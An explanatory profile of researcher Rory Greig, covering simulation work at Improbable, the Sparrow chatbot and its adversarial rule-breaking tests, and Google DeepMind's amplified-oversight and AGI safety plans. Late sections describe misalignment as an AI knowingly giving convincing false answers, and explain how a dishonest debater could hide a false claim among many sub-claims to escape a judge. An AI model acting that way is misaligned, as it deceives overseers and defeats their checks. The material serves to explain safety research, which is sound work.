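# Rory Greig: career path into Google DeepMind's AGI safety work

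## Career outline and sources

Rory Greig built computer simulations at Improbable, a UK technology company, and later worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Most of his known work in the field is about how developers can use people's opinions of an AI system's answers to improve it, and what they can do once the answers become too hard for people to check.

The dated record of Greig's career is short. *Generating Agent Based Models From Scratch With Genetic Programming* (Greig and Arranz, 2021), presented at an online workshop in June 2021, showed how to produce simulation code automatically. The Inverse Generative Social Science Workshop's *Abstracts* list both men under "Improbable, United Kingdom". In 2022 Greig co-authored DeepMind's paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on people's judgements of its answers. *Learning Interpretable Logic for Agent-Based Models from Domain Independent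 Primitives* (Greig, Major and colleagues, 2023) extended the simulation work in March 2023. In 2025 Greig co-authored Google DeepMind's long paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The latest entry, from October 2025, is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments on how AI can help people check facts and gives Greig's affiliation as Google DeepMind.

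Web searches found no biography or profile that gives Greig's education, job titles or present employer. The closest thing to a clue about education is a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Greig asked someone who had just won funding whether they had lined up a PhD place first and whether they had told their employer. Greig mentioned considering something similar, so a change of direction was on Greig's mind at the time, but the question doesn't show whether Greig already had a doctorate or ever started one.

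### Alignment, human feedback and amplified oversight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because an instruction rarely captures everything the person giving it wants. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), a talk by one of Greig's colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a parent who tells a child that there should be nothing on the floor and comes back to find all the toys piled on the bed. The child has followed the instruction but ignored its purpose. Bridgers, a cognitive scientist, used to study how people learn to exploit such loopholes.

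Developers try to close the gap with human feedback: people's judgements of AI outputs, which they use to train or evaluate a model. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers train a second model to predict those choices. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. (A rater is whoever judges the output, and can be a person or another AI model.)

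The obvious weakness is that the model learns whatever the raters reward, and raters sometimes reward answers that look right but aren't. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) partly blame time pressure, because hurried raters make mistakes that training then builds into the system. Longer and more complex outputs make this worse.

Bridgers described the long-run problem as two crossing lines, a model's ability to produce work and people's ability to supervise it. Past the crossing point, people can no longer supervise it adequately. Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, tries to keep people's ability to supervise rising by using AI to help them check AI work they could not check well alone. In a post on the Alignment Forum that Greig co-wrote, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described two approaches. In rater assistance, an AI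 assistant might point out flaws in an answer before a person rates it. In hybridisation, people and an AI rater work separately, and each item goes to whichever of them is more likely to judge it correctly.

The post gives two reasons to keep people in the process even if AI raters keep getting better. The main one is that people and AI have different strengths and weaknesses, so a combination could beat both. Experiments can test this claim. The second, more philosophical reason is that people are accurate by definition on questions of human values. A commenter on the forum objected that people give different answers in different contexts, and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection.

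Bridgers, replying on behalf of the authors, conceded that the word "accuracy" might mislead. She said the claim they wanted to defend was that humans are the source of information about human values, however hard it is to extract. She proposed that carefully chosen people deliberate over a set of questions, an AI turn their answers into draft principles, and the people then criticise the draft. The commenter agreed about the source but still thought that trying to make people more accurate was doomed, and preferred teaching AI a notion of human values that is robust to human inconsistency. On having people review an AI's draft, the commenter replied that a committee of humans is a physical system, so an AI good enough at prediction could work out what the committee would decide and use that without the committee ever meeting.

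The two sides dispute how much human judgement is needed and for how long. The commenter's plan also requires some, because even a very good prediction of the committee must be checked against real committees at some point, or nobody would know it was good. The reply was written jointly, so it is weak evidence of Greig's own views.

### Dating the move from Improbable to DeepMind

According to the Oxford Mathematical Institute, Improbable builds large-scale simulations and virtual worlds to help with real-world decisions, and is particularly interested in agent-based models of social systems. These models simulate many individuals, such as people, firms or governments, that each follow their own rules, and the behaviour of the whole results from their interactions. Improbable Defence, the name in later sources, was evidently the part of the business that served defence customers.

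The simulation author and the AI safety author are very probably the same person. The computer science bibliography dblp lists both the 2023 simulation article and the 2022 Sparrow paper under a single record, *Rory Greig*. Another author profile, also titled *Rory Greig*, has the same two papers plus one from a 2021 conference on artificial life. These records are not conclusive, because bibliographies occasionally merge people who share a name, and the second profile may well draw on the same data as the first. The better evidence is on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Greig both disclosed a past job at Improbable Defence and discussed what the study of complex systems could offer AI safety.

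Greig was at Improbable at the time of the June 2021 workshop, the earliest dated evidence here. The next is the Sparrow paper, which lists Greig as an author. Authorship doesn't prove employment, but Sparrow was DeepMind's own project, so Greig had probably joined the laboratory by the end of 2022. The move probably came some months before the paper, since people normally work on a project for a while before publishing it. That most likely puts it between mid-2021 and late 2022.

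The 2023 article seems at first to contradict this. *Learning Interpretable Logic for Agent-Based Models from Domain Independent Primitives* was published on 31 March 2023, after Greig's name had already appeared on a DeepMind paper, but it lists only Improbable Defence and a second British company, Cosimmetry, as affiliations.

A printed affiliation can lag behind a job change for two ordinary reasons. Journals can take months to accept a paper, and this one received the manuscript on 24 October 2022 and accepted it five months later. Authors also often list the institution where they did the work, even if they have since left, because that institution paid for it. In this case the work began by 2021, when Greig and Arranz presented the experiments that the article builds on. The article adds tests with noisy data and a closer analysis of the generated code.

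One co-author's career helps to explain the second company, Cosimmetry. Sebastian Bending was a research engineer at Improbable from May 2022 to January 2023 and has worked at Cosimmetry since then, according to The Org's *Sebastian Bending*. Bending therefore changed jobs while the article was under review. Cosimmetry does similar work to Improbable, combining behavioural science, AI and simulation for decision makers, mainly in national security and defence, according to ADS Group's *Cosimmetry Ltd*. If the Cosimmetry affiliation is Bending's, somebody updated it between submission and publication, and the article mixes old employers with new ones. Greig's affiliation is more likely to be Improbable Defence, since both the workshop abstract and the forum comment point there and nothing else connects Greig with Cosimmetry.

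Bending's dates also show that at least one author joined the company well after the 2021 workshop, so some of the work, or at least some of the writing, must have happened in mid-2022. Greig could have contributed while still at Improbable or finished the article after leaving.

In the forum comment, Greig suggested places where a software engineer could do some good, named Improbable Defence and two other simulation companies, and added, "I am a former employee and current shareholder". Greig had therefore left the job by the time of the comment, which supports reading the 2023 affiliation as a record of past work. The wording doesn't give the year Greig left, so it can't narrow the window left by the workshop and the Sparrow paper.

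### Google DeepMind's safety teams

The part of Google DeepMind closest to Greig's work is the AGI Safety and Alignment team. In a recruitment post, Google DeepMind called it the company's primary team for technical approaches to severe harms from AI systems. One of the team's two themes, AGI alignment, includes amplified oversight and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models.

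The team grew out of two earlier teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. Geoffrey Irving used to lead Scalable Alignment, whose remit covered AGI safety broadly and the safety of large language models specifically, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. He is now chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Sparrow, a conversational language model, would have fitted that remit well, but this alone doesn't show that Greig was on Irving's team.

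Rohin Shah, who has worked on AI safety since 2017, heads the current team. In an interview with Wiblin, Shah disagreed with the common view among safety researchers that AI systems will probably acquire goals disastrously at odds with human ones unless people work very hard to prevent it. He saw no particularly compelling argument that this happens by default. So not everyone who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind expects disaster. The team's stated purpose requires only that severe harm be possible and worth preventing.

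Other senior posts overlap with Shah's, and the titles alone don't show who reports to whom. Google DeepMind has had a director of AI safety and alignment, who is also an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Allan Dafoe is director of frontier safety and governance, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. Dafoe's background is in political science and AI governance, whereas the AGI Safety and Alignment team works on technical methods.

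Greig's clearest affiliation is with a small group called Rater Assist. Bridgers and colleagues named its six members as Vladimir Mikulik, Sophie Bridgers, Tian Huey Teh, Rishub Jain, Greig and Lili Janzer. The order was random and the contributions equal, so Greig's position in the list doesn't indicate seniority. The group very probably belonged to the AGI Safety and Alignment team, since Bridgers introduced herself as a member of that team when she presented the group's fact-checking work in July 2024, and Shah co-wrote the Alignment Forum post.

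Research engineers do much of the work in such teams. An advertisement for another part of the laboratory, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Discovery Team*, describes people who work alongside research scientists and software engineers. They build prototypes, make algorithms run at larger scale, overcome technical obstacles, and design, run and analyse experiments. They are also expected to contribute their own research ideas, so their role overlaps with that of the scientists. On Rater Assist, comparable work would include building an AI fact-checker that can search the web and the interface through which raters use it.

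Shah explained to Wiblin part of why this is difficult at a company that ships products. Everyone's work has to go into a single set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and the model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once. A change made for safety can interfere with several other constraints in ways nobody anticipated.

The engineering route was also more open to someone with Greig's background. In its recruitment post, Google DeepMind said it planned to hire mostly engineers in the first round and encouraged strong software engineers with only some machine learning experience to apply for research engineer roles. Greig, who had spent years writing simulation software, fit that description. Greig also viewed research engineering favorably in general, and argued on the forum that research engineers in universities were neglected because industry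 paid better.

### The latest trace

The affiliation on the October 2025 paper could also be out of date. Bridgers had described the research in her talk fifteen months earlier, when she had no results to share. Greig might have left Google DeepMind in the meantime and kept the affiliation, just as the 2023 article still listed Improbable Defence.

Greig was probably still at Google DeepMind when Jain and colleagues finalised their paper in 2025. They gave Mikulik the note "Work done while previously at Google DeepMind" but did not give Greig one. Because they distinguished people who had left from people who had not, Greig's listing is better evidence than an affiliation alone.

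A search for preprints finds none by Greig from 2026. In October Shi and colleagues published a follow-up to the Rater Assist research, with Jain, by then at Sampura Research, as lead and corresponding author. Greig is not among the 23 authors, but neither are Bridgers, Janzer, Teh and Mikulik. Jain had assembled a new group elsewhere, so Greig's absence is to be expected whether or not Greig had stayed at Google DeepMind.

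## Simulation research and early writing on AI safety

To simulate a flock of birds or a population of voters, a modeller has to write down the rule that each individual follows. This is usually the hardest part, because often nobody knows the real rule and the modeller may guess wrong. At the June 2021 workshop, Greig and Arranz proposed having a computer search for the rule. They developed the idea further with Chris Major, Michalina Pacholska and Sebastian Bending in *Learning Interpretable Logic for Agent-Based Models from Domain Independent Primitives*, which uses the same method.

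### How the search works

The method is a form of genetic programming, which finds a program by repeatedly mutating candidates and keeping the best. The modeller still writes the outer shell of the simulation by hand, including the code that loops through the agents and moves them. Only the update function, which decides what each agent does next, starts out empty.

A candidate program is a list of instructions. Each one applies a single operator, such as plus or square root, to one or two values and stores the result in a memory slot for later instructions to use. Programs can contain IF conditions but not loops, because loops could run forever and would make the search much larger.

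The computer runs every candidate program on a set of examples, copies the best ones, changes the copies at random and repeats. Unlike many genetic algorithms, it never combines two parent programs. The population is split into separate pools that occasionally exchange members, so one early success is less likely to take over every pool.

Earlier researchers had mostly started from an existing model and rearranged its parts, so their results stayed close to what the modeller already believed. Greig's team wanted building blocks that were not specific to the subject. To model flocking, they used 23 operators, covering arithmetic, trigonometry, comparisons and simple vector operations. Two earlier projects had used four and six operators.

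To score a candidate, the computer compares its output with that of a reference model, which a person wrote. If Y is the reference model's answer for one agent at one moment and Ŷ is the candidate's, the loss is

loss = Σ (Y − Ŷ)²

summed over all the examples. A lower loss is better, and zero means a perfect match.

### The flocking experiment

The first reference model was a version of Boids, a well-known flocking simulation from 1987. Each bird avoids collisions (separation), matches its neighbours' velocity (alignment) and moves towards the group (cohesion). The reference rule also gives the bird some momentum. It adds these four terms and then rescales the result so that every bird flies at a speed of 5:

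new velocity = 5 × (sum of the four terms) ÷ (length of that sum)

Suppose a bird is flying right with velocity (5, 0). Relative to this, its neighbours' velocity is (−1, 1.5). The centre of the closest birds is at (0, −8), just below it, and the centre of the larger surrounding group is at (80, 120). These inputs are invented, but the weights are the real ones:

- Momentum: 0.28 × (5, 0) = (1.4, 0)
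- Separation: −0.03 × (0, −8) = (0, 0.24)
- Alignment: 0.32 × (−1, 1.5) = (−0.32, 0.48)
- Cohesion: 0.0015 × (80, 120) = (0.12, 0.18)

The terms add up to (1.2, 0.9), which has length 1.5. Rescaling to length 5 gives a new velocity of (4, 3).

A program from an early stage of the actual search gives a rival prediction. When enough other birds are around, it adds the bird's own velocity to the neighbours' relative velocity and rescales the result to length 4.866. It has no separation or cohesion. For the invented bird it gives about (4.56, 1.71), so its squared error is (4 − 4.56)² + (3 − 1.71)², or about 1.98. The best program from the end of the search gives about (3.98, 3.02), with a squared error below 0.001.

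The real experiment did this for 1,400 birds over 25 steps, giving 35,000 pairs of inputs and outputs. After about 8 hours on a rented cloud machine, the best program had a loss of 3.558, or about 0.0001 per pair. The early program averaged about 0.004 per pair, so the invented bird is an unusually hard case. When the team ran the evolved rule and the reference rule for 80 steps, many of the birds ended up in roughly the same places under both rules.

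The winning program had 21 instructions, several of which did nothing useful. An automatic simplifier cut it to four lines. Because the rule rescales the velocity at the end, only the ratios between the weights matter, and the two rules can be compared by dividing each by its own weight on the neighbours' velocity:

| Input | Hand-written rule | Evolved program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bird's own velocity | 0.875 | 0.874 |
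| Neighbours' relative velocity | 1 | 1 |
| Centre of the closest birds | −0.094 | −0.098 |
| Centre of the larger group | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |

So the search did more than imitate the flock's appearance. It recovered almost exactly the rule that had produced the data.

The search improved in jumps. Momentum, alignment and separation appeared early. The loss then fell from 193.6 to 146.9 when the program began rescaling the velocity, although separation dropped out of the program around the same time and the search had to find it again. Another large drop came with cohesion, when the birds' paths started to curve towards each other. In nine further runs, every search reached a low loss, and five found rescaling, separation and cohesion in that order.

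The search built the program from scratch, but it received the same four inputs that the hand-written rule uses, plus two counts of neighbours that it could ignore. It also had a ready-made operator for rescaling a vector. Someone studying real birds would first have to work out that these inputs were the right things to measure.

### Opinions, noise and the missing real data

To show that the method wasn't specific to flocking, the team tried a model of how opinions spread. Each of 1,000 agents holds an opinion between 0 and 1. Two agents meet at random, and their opinions move closer together only if they differ by less than 0.2. This rule is harder to find by mutation because the program needs a condition as well as a formula. The reference rule is four lines long but becomes 11 instructions in the search language.

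The main run used 13 operators and data from 25,000 meetings, and reached a loss of 0.051. Its output was almost identical to the reference model's, with the same two clusters of opinion. The program reproduced the 0.2 threshold with a polynomial that a human modeller would be unlikely to write.

One of ten repeat runs produced an essentially perfect solution, and its logic is easier to follow. The program takes the difference h between the two opinions and checks whether 1/h² is greater than 24.9944, which is true when h is smaller than about 0.2. If so, the first agent moves by half the difference and the second by a quarter. For opinions of 0.5 and 0.6, 1/h² is 100, so the agents move to 0.55 and 0.575. For 0.3 and 0.7, it is 6.25, so they don't move. The uneven movement is correct because the reference rule also moved the first agent twice as far as the second.

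Three of the ten runs got stuck before finding a good program. Their programs didn't subtract one opinion from the other, a step that every successful run included. The team couldn't fully explain the failures but suspected that the search landscape was too rough, with small changes to a program often causing large changes in its score.

The team then tested the best programs on 1,000 fresh runs of each reference model. The programs stayed accurate, so they had not merely memorised the training examples. The team also added random noise to the training data, repeated the search and scored the results against clean data. The flocking results held up, but the opinion results got suddenly worse when the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.3, and again at 0.6. This isn't very surprising, because noise that large exceeds the 0.2 threshold the search has to detect.

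The team also tried to make the programs shorter by penalising length, since a rule that nobody can read is of little use to a modeller. At first this stopped all progress. They attributed this to the penalty removing useless instructions that later mutations could have made useful. Penalising only the instructions that affected the output worked better and produced an opinion program with nine working instructions, but it did not shorten the flocking programs.

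The most important limit of *Learning Interpretable Logic for Agent-Based Models from Domain Independent Primitives* is that all its target data came from hand-written models; no real data was available. The paper shows that the search can recover a simple rule if one exists and the right inputs are provided. This is a sensible first test, but it revealed nothing new about birds or opinions.

Real data would also be harder to use. The scoring method needs each agent's state immediately before and after every update, and it can score one step at a time only because these agents have no hidden state. People have hidden states, such as moods and memories, and surveys seldom record what someone thought just before and just after a conversation. People also don't always react the same way to the same situation. Senanayake and Kieu (2024) took up this last difficulty in *Inverse Generative Approach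 for Identifying Agent-Based Models from Stochastic Primitives* by evolving rules from building blocks that include chance.

### The case for simulation

On 8 June 2021, the day the workshop opened, Greig posted a broader case for this kind of work on the Effective Altruism Forum as rory_greig. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Greig wanted its members to take an interest in complexity science, the study of systems whose overall behaviour arises from many interacting parts.

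Greig believed strongly that simulations of complex systems are a powerful tool for institutional decision making, and was less confident that complexity science could help with many of the movement's other causes. Greig disclaimed any academic expertise in the field and wrote mainly from several years of experience building simulations.

The argument for the strong belief starts from interactions. Traders in a financial market react to each other, so you can't predict the market by adding up what each would do alone. Standard economic models often get around this by assuming that everyone is alike and rational. An agent-based model can represent different people with limited knowledge, and a government can use it to test a policy before imposing it. In a pandemic, for example, it could test a lockdown that part of the population ignores.

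Greig's main example was Covid-19, both in this post and in a later one about preparing for the next pandemic. An agent-based model from Imperial College London predicted 500,000 deaths in the UK if the government did nothing, which contributed to its decision to order a lockdown in March 2020. Greig thought the model was clearly flawed. It left out the precautions people would have taken without a lockdown, and its developers had hurriedly adapted messy code from an old influenza model. Greig blamed a lack of earlier investment rather than the team.

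As part of a Royal Society initiative, Greig and a colleague rewrote the core of an academic epidemic model to run on graphics processors. This made it 10,000 times faster, cutting a run from hours to seconds. The project used the model to estimate how many people would have died if the first lockdown had started a week earlier. The faster model lets researchers test many more scenarios and see how much the results depend on uncertain assumptions.

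Greig proposed joining disease models to models of the economy, supply chains and human behaviour, so that governments could foresee the side effects of a lockdown. A commenter wondered whether this was circular, since a model has to include supply chains to predict trouble there, and modellers would include them only if they already expected trouble. Another replied that people may understand each simple interaction without being able to work out their combined effect. That is a reasonable answer for known connections between systems, but it doesn't help with connections that nobody thought to include.

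Greig also acknowledged that extra detail gives a model more ways to be wrong, and that small errors in the starting conditions can grow until the forecast is useless. Greig therefore valued simulations more for showing a range of plausible outcomes than for exact predictions. Another weakness Greig acknowledged is that simulations are hard to adapt to new subjects, because someone has to write new rules each time, whereas a deep learning method can train on new data. The genetic programming research was an attempt to reduce this work.

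### Complex systems and AI safety

AI safety was one of seven areas where Greig thought these tools might help. Greig found it plausible that the arrival of powerful AI could be modelled as a complex system of many interacting humans and AI agents. There might be an "AI ecosystem" of powerful but narrow systems instead of one dominant machine. Greig cited scenarios by Paul Christiano, and by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in which the danger comes partly from interactions among many people and AI systems. A simulation might also show how military AI could set off an arms race.

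In the same passage, Greig was "not completely sure" that anyone understood these scenarios well enough to build a useful simulation, but thought the attempt might still suggest new ways of thinking. Greig also warned that more sophisticated simulated environments for training AI could increase the risk of poorly aligned systems. The most speculative suggestion, offered only as a "perhaps", was that measuring complexity might help ensure that AI preserves complex life. Greig did not say how this would work.

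The caution was justified. A modeller can compare a simulated flock of birds with a real one, but in 2021 there was no society of advanced AI agents to compare a simulation with. The simulation's results would have depended almost entirely on its author's assumptions.

### The exchange with djbinder

A forum member called djbinder, who had a background in theoretical physics, attacked the post's whole framework. The only meaningful definition of a complex system, djbinder argued, is a system that mathematics can't currently analyse. Such systems need not have anything else in common, so djbinder compared studying them as a group to studying all the animals that aren't jellyfish, snails, lemurs or sting rays. Complexity scientists don't stick to this definition either, djbinder added, since they like to discuss the Ising model of magnetism, which physicists solved exactly in 1944.

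According to djbinder, the field's useful concepts, such as phase transitions, came from physics and mathematics, while its own favourites, such as "emergence", were too vague to explain anything. Researchers use even the precise concepts carelessly, often claiming to have found a power law (a particular mathematical relationship between the size of something and how common it is) when other distributions fit the data about as well.

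Greig rejected the definition, arguing that the main hallmark of a complex system was surprisingly sophisticated behaviour arising from apparently simple rules, whether or not anyone could analyse it mathematically. This accounts for the Ising model, which can be both complex and solved. It works less well as a definition, because what counts as surprising depends on how much the observer already knows.

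Greig conceded that "complexity" and "emergence" had no formal definitions and that the field was prone to hype, but pointed out that "meaning" and "consciousness" are important concepts that also lack them. Greig thought the real disagreement was about whether "complexity science" was a useful umbrella term. Greig believed that it encouraged researchers to cross between disciplines, and credited it with bringing new ideas into economics. In djbinder's view, ideas already moved fairly freely between fields, and when they didn't, it was usually because they weren't useful in the new one.

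Greig also admitted that most complexity scientists rarely mention complexity or emergence in their published papers. He took this as a sign that they do rigorous work in particular fields, while djbinder took it as evidence that the concepts contribute nothing to the research. djbinder's argument was stronger, as Greig's own research illustrates. The search for a flocking rule needs examples, operators and a loss function, and would run the same way if nobody had coined the term "complex system".

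But this mostly counts against Greig's weaker belief. A simulation can help a government plan for a pandemic whatever its field is called, and djbinder did not object to discussing agent-based models under their own name. Another commenter, Venkatesh, read the post as essentially a recommendation to use such models. Greig agreed and said that perhaps this part should have been a separate post.

### From simulation to AI safety

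Greig was already interested in AI safety while working on simulations. On the rory_greig profile, Greig listed a job as a research scientist at Improbable and wrote, "I am also very interested in AI safety, and AI research in general."

Several comments show Greig looking for a way into AI safety work. One post urged newcomers to start their own AI safety project instead of spending months on prerequisites. Greig "massively" agreed, saying that a project teaches skills researchers need anyway, such as prioritisation. Greig also asked whether reproducing an existing paper might be a good compromise between studying and original research. When someone warned that beginners might need a course first, Greig answered that they could try a project, find out what they lacked and then take the course, though starting with something much too hard might demoralise them.

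Greig's question about funded study, mentioned earlier, suggests a more specific plan. In the post that prompted it, *Crazy ideas sometimes do work*, a forum member called Aryeh described getting a grant that replaced half of Aryeh's salary, leaving 20 hours a week for the job and 20 for a PhD related to AI safety. Aryeh told Greig that a former professor had already offered to supervise a PhD, and that Aryeh spoke to the employer only after first emailing the fund. Greig thanked Aryeh, but there is no sign of what Greig did with the information.

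Greig's comments seem to be listed from newest to oldest, since the thank-you to Aryeh is above the question it answers. The remarks on projects and funded study come after the June 2021 reply to djbinder and before the comment that mentions leaving Improbable Defence. Greig was therefore probably thinking about how to retrain during the last part of that job or shortly after it. The move looks like a planned career change rather than the chance result of a job offer.

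In the pandemic post, Greig described working as a research engineer in AI safety after more than six years of building simulations at Improbable Defence. In another comment written after leaving Improbable, Greig called complex systems an under-explored perspective for AI safety and asked about modelling the race to build AGI in the same way.

Greig said only that the switch was "for a variety of reasons", and the earlier writing doesn't explain them. In it, Greig gave AI safety no special priority over pandemics or climate change, and was more confident about simulation for governments than about anything to do with AI. A reader in June 2021 might well have expected Greig to go into pandemic modelling, which Greig was still urging others to take up after leaving the field. The posts and comments also don't explain why Greig chose DeepMind over a university or a charity, or why someone so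 interested in societies of AI agents went on to study how people judge the answers of a single model.

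## The Sparrow dialogue agent and the 2025 AGI safety paper

Greig's first known project at DeepMind was engineering work on Sparrow, a chatbot that answered factual questions and could search the web for evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sparrow. Greig is one of the paper's 34 authors, all with a DeepMind affiliation, so he had joined by September 2022.

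A statement at the end of the paper lists Greig under training infrastructure, with nine others, and under model serving (the software that runs a model so that people can talk to it), with five others. Greig isn't listed under the design of the reward models, the collection of human judgements, the evaluations or the writing, so the method and the conclusions were mainly other people's work.

Sparrow was built on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Training it was a hard engineering problem because it meant running five models of that size at once. The team fit them in memory by sharing most of the layers between them, so that only the top layers differed. Glaese and colleagues don't say which parts of the system Greig built.

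### How people trained Sparrow

The team started with Chinchilla and a hand-written prompt that demonstrated good behaviour in a conversation. They then paid people to do two kinds of task.

In the comparison task, a rater saw an unfinished conversation with several possible replies and picked the best, which then became part of the conversation. To teach Sparrow when to search, the team offered four replies, two with evidence from the web and two without. The rater also judged whether each reply was plausible and whether the quoted evidence supported it.

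In the attack task, the rater received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether the attempt had worked. The team wrote 23 rules for training, including "Do not offer financial advice" and a ban on claiming to have feelings. Giving people one rule at a time led them to test for failures they would otherwise have neglected. Few thought of financial advice when the team just asked them to make the chatbot do something harmful.

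From these judgements the team trained two kinds of reward model (a model that predicts raters' judgements). The preference model gives each reply a score s. The predicted chance that a rater picks reply i is

P(i) = e^(sᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(sⱼ)

where the sum covers all the replies on offer. If four replies score 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the predicted chances are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' actual choices. The rule model takes a conversation and one rule, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule.

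Both models then guided the reinforcement learning. During this training, Sparrow also wrote the user's messages, which let the team generate long conversations without a person.

The reward models had a second use once Sparrow was answering people. The best version drafted eight replies to each message and displayed the one with the highest combined score. Four drafts used no evidence. For the other four, Sparrow wrote two search queries, retrieved two Google results for each and based one draft on each result. If one of these won, the user saw the web excerpt beside the reply. The combined score was

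score = e^s ÷ (e^s + e^a) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

where a is the average preference score and each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules.

This formula is forgiving enough that an attractive reply could pass the final check despite a serious violation. In an invented example with 23 rules, a draft almost certainly breaks one rule (r = 0.01) and certainly follows the rest. The rule part of its score is still 0.82. If its preference score is one point above average, the preference part is 0.73 and the total is 0.60. That beats a harmless draft with an average preference score, which gets 0.50.

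### What the training achieved

When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a version of Chinchilla that the team had merely prompted to search every time. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

Raters checked answers only against the web page excerpt, which could itself be wrong, so the 78% is not an accuracy rate. Some of the authors separately fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations and rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They added that anyone looking for errors would find them easily.

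The 8% is an average over rules, and the training brought no improvement on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The team had collected fewer attacks on these rules, out of concern for the raters' well-being. Sparrow could also find web pages that backed up medical advice or a stereotype, so the search feature sometimes made a bad answer more convincing.

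Rules about single replies also miss problems that appear only across many replies. On one test of gender stereotypes, reinforcement learning raised the bias score from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 is balanced and 1 means always choosing the stereotyped answer.

The use of specific rules is probably the best-supported idea in the Sparrow paper. Raters agreed more about whether a conversation broke any specific rule than about whether it was harmful in general (0.53 against 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement). A rule-by-rule classifier trained on half the data also outperformed a general one trained on all of it.

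### From human raters to AI assistance

Sparrow is now mainly of historical interest, but commercial products later used its basic method. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's developers collected several responses to each prompt and used feedback on them to train reward models for their first Gemini model.

Developers have since handed much of the judging to AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and an AI uses them to criticise and revise answers and to supply feedback for training. In deliberative alignment, a model reasons about a written safety policy and checks its work against that policy. Both methods use written rules, as Sparrow did, but need far fewer human judgements.

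The Sparrow team had already seen why people need help judging a dialogue agent's replies. Their paper includes an edited version of their own discussion about one reply, in which Sparrow told a user looking for a boyfriend that it was "clearly not a male". One author objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed. A third then noticed that the reply implied Sparrow had a gender. If people who helped to create the system needed this much discussion, a paid rater working alone would often miss such details.

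Glaese and colleagues suggested that capable chatbots could supply the corrections instead, and said they chose to work on dialogue partly to build infrastructure for this. So Greig's engineering work on Sparrow supported an idea that Greig later studied directly on the Rater Assist team.

### The plan for AGI safety

The 2025 paper, which also names Greig as an author, sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI, meaning harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. Shah and colleagues group the risks into four areas:

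- Misuse: a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly acts against its developers' intent, for example by giving a convincing answer that it has the information to recognise as false.
- Mistakes: the AI does harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that it doesn't know needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interactions of many people, organisations and AI systems, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented it.

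The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. The authors expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes and think structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a single developer can't provide.

The 2025 paper's safety plan rests on five main assumptions. AI will keep developing along roughly current lines, and its abilities won't stop at the human level. The timing is very uncertain, but powerful systems by 2030 are plausible. AI that does research could speed up further progress. Finally, abilities won't leap ahead without a matching jump in inputs such as computing power and research effort. The plan depends heavily on this last assumption because it allows Google DeepMind to test its methods on each generation of models and leave more distant dangers for later.

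### Amplified oversight in the plan

Amplified oversight is the first step in the plan for addressing misalignment and the part closest to Greig's research. Shah and colleagues want a person's feedback to be as good as it would be if the person understood all the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect.

They give the example of an AI that writes a contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second AI could point to a flaw in a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether the flaw was real.

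The second AI might be wrong or misleading, so the next step is debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's output before a human judge. Suppose a claim rests on two smaller claims, each of those on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level then has over a million claims, far too many to check. In a debate, the opponent picks one disputed claim at each level, so the judge has to check only one claim at the bottom.

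This works only if lies are easier to expose than to defend, which isn't always so. A dishonest debater can split an argument into many parts so that one is false but neither side knows which. With 1,000 parts, an opponent who guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one.

Debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in two early studies with human debaters. A later study found that it helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Shah and colleagues still planned to focus most on debate, largely because of its theoretical strengths.

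The 2025 AGI safety paper gives only a few paragraphs to human-AI complementarity, the specialism of Greig's team. It warns mainly about over-reliance, where a rater who receives an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which defeats the purpose of having a person there. The paper therefore treats how an assistant presents its help as a research problem, which Rater Assist's fact-checking experiments took up. It also describes hybridisation as an alternative. A nearby passage warns that tired raters may prefer longer answers, a habit that training can then exaggerate.

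### Reception and a critic's objection

The headline of Nolan (2025), *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, presented a plausible date as a prediction, though the article quoted the authors' uncertainty. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, praised Google DeepMind for its honesty about misalignment and wondered why such warnings from AI developers didn't attract more attention.

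In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) also praised the company for publishing a plan but thought amplified oversight would fail when it mattered most. He argued that people can't understand all of an advanced AI's reasons, and that some of those reasons may be impossible to put into words. He said that having two models look for flaws in each other's work is a much lower standard than the stated goal. He proposed testing how well people who can't program judge code with an AI's help.

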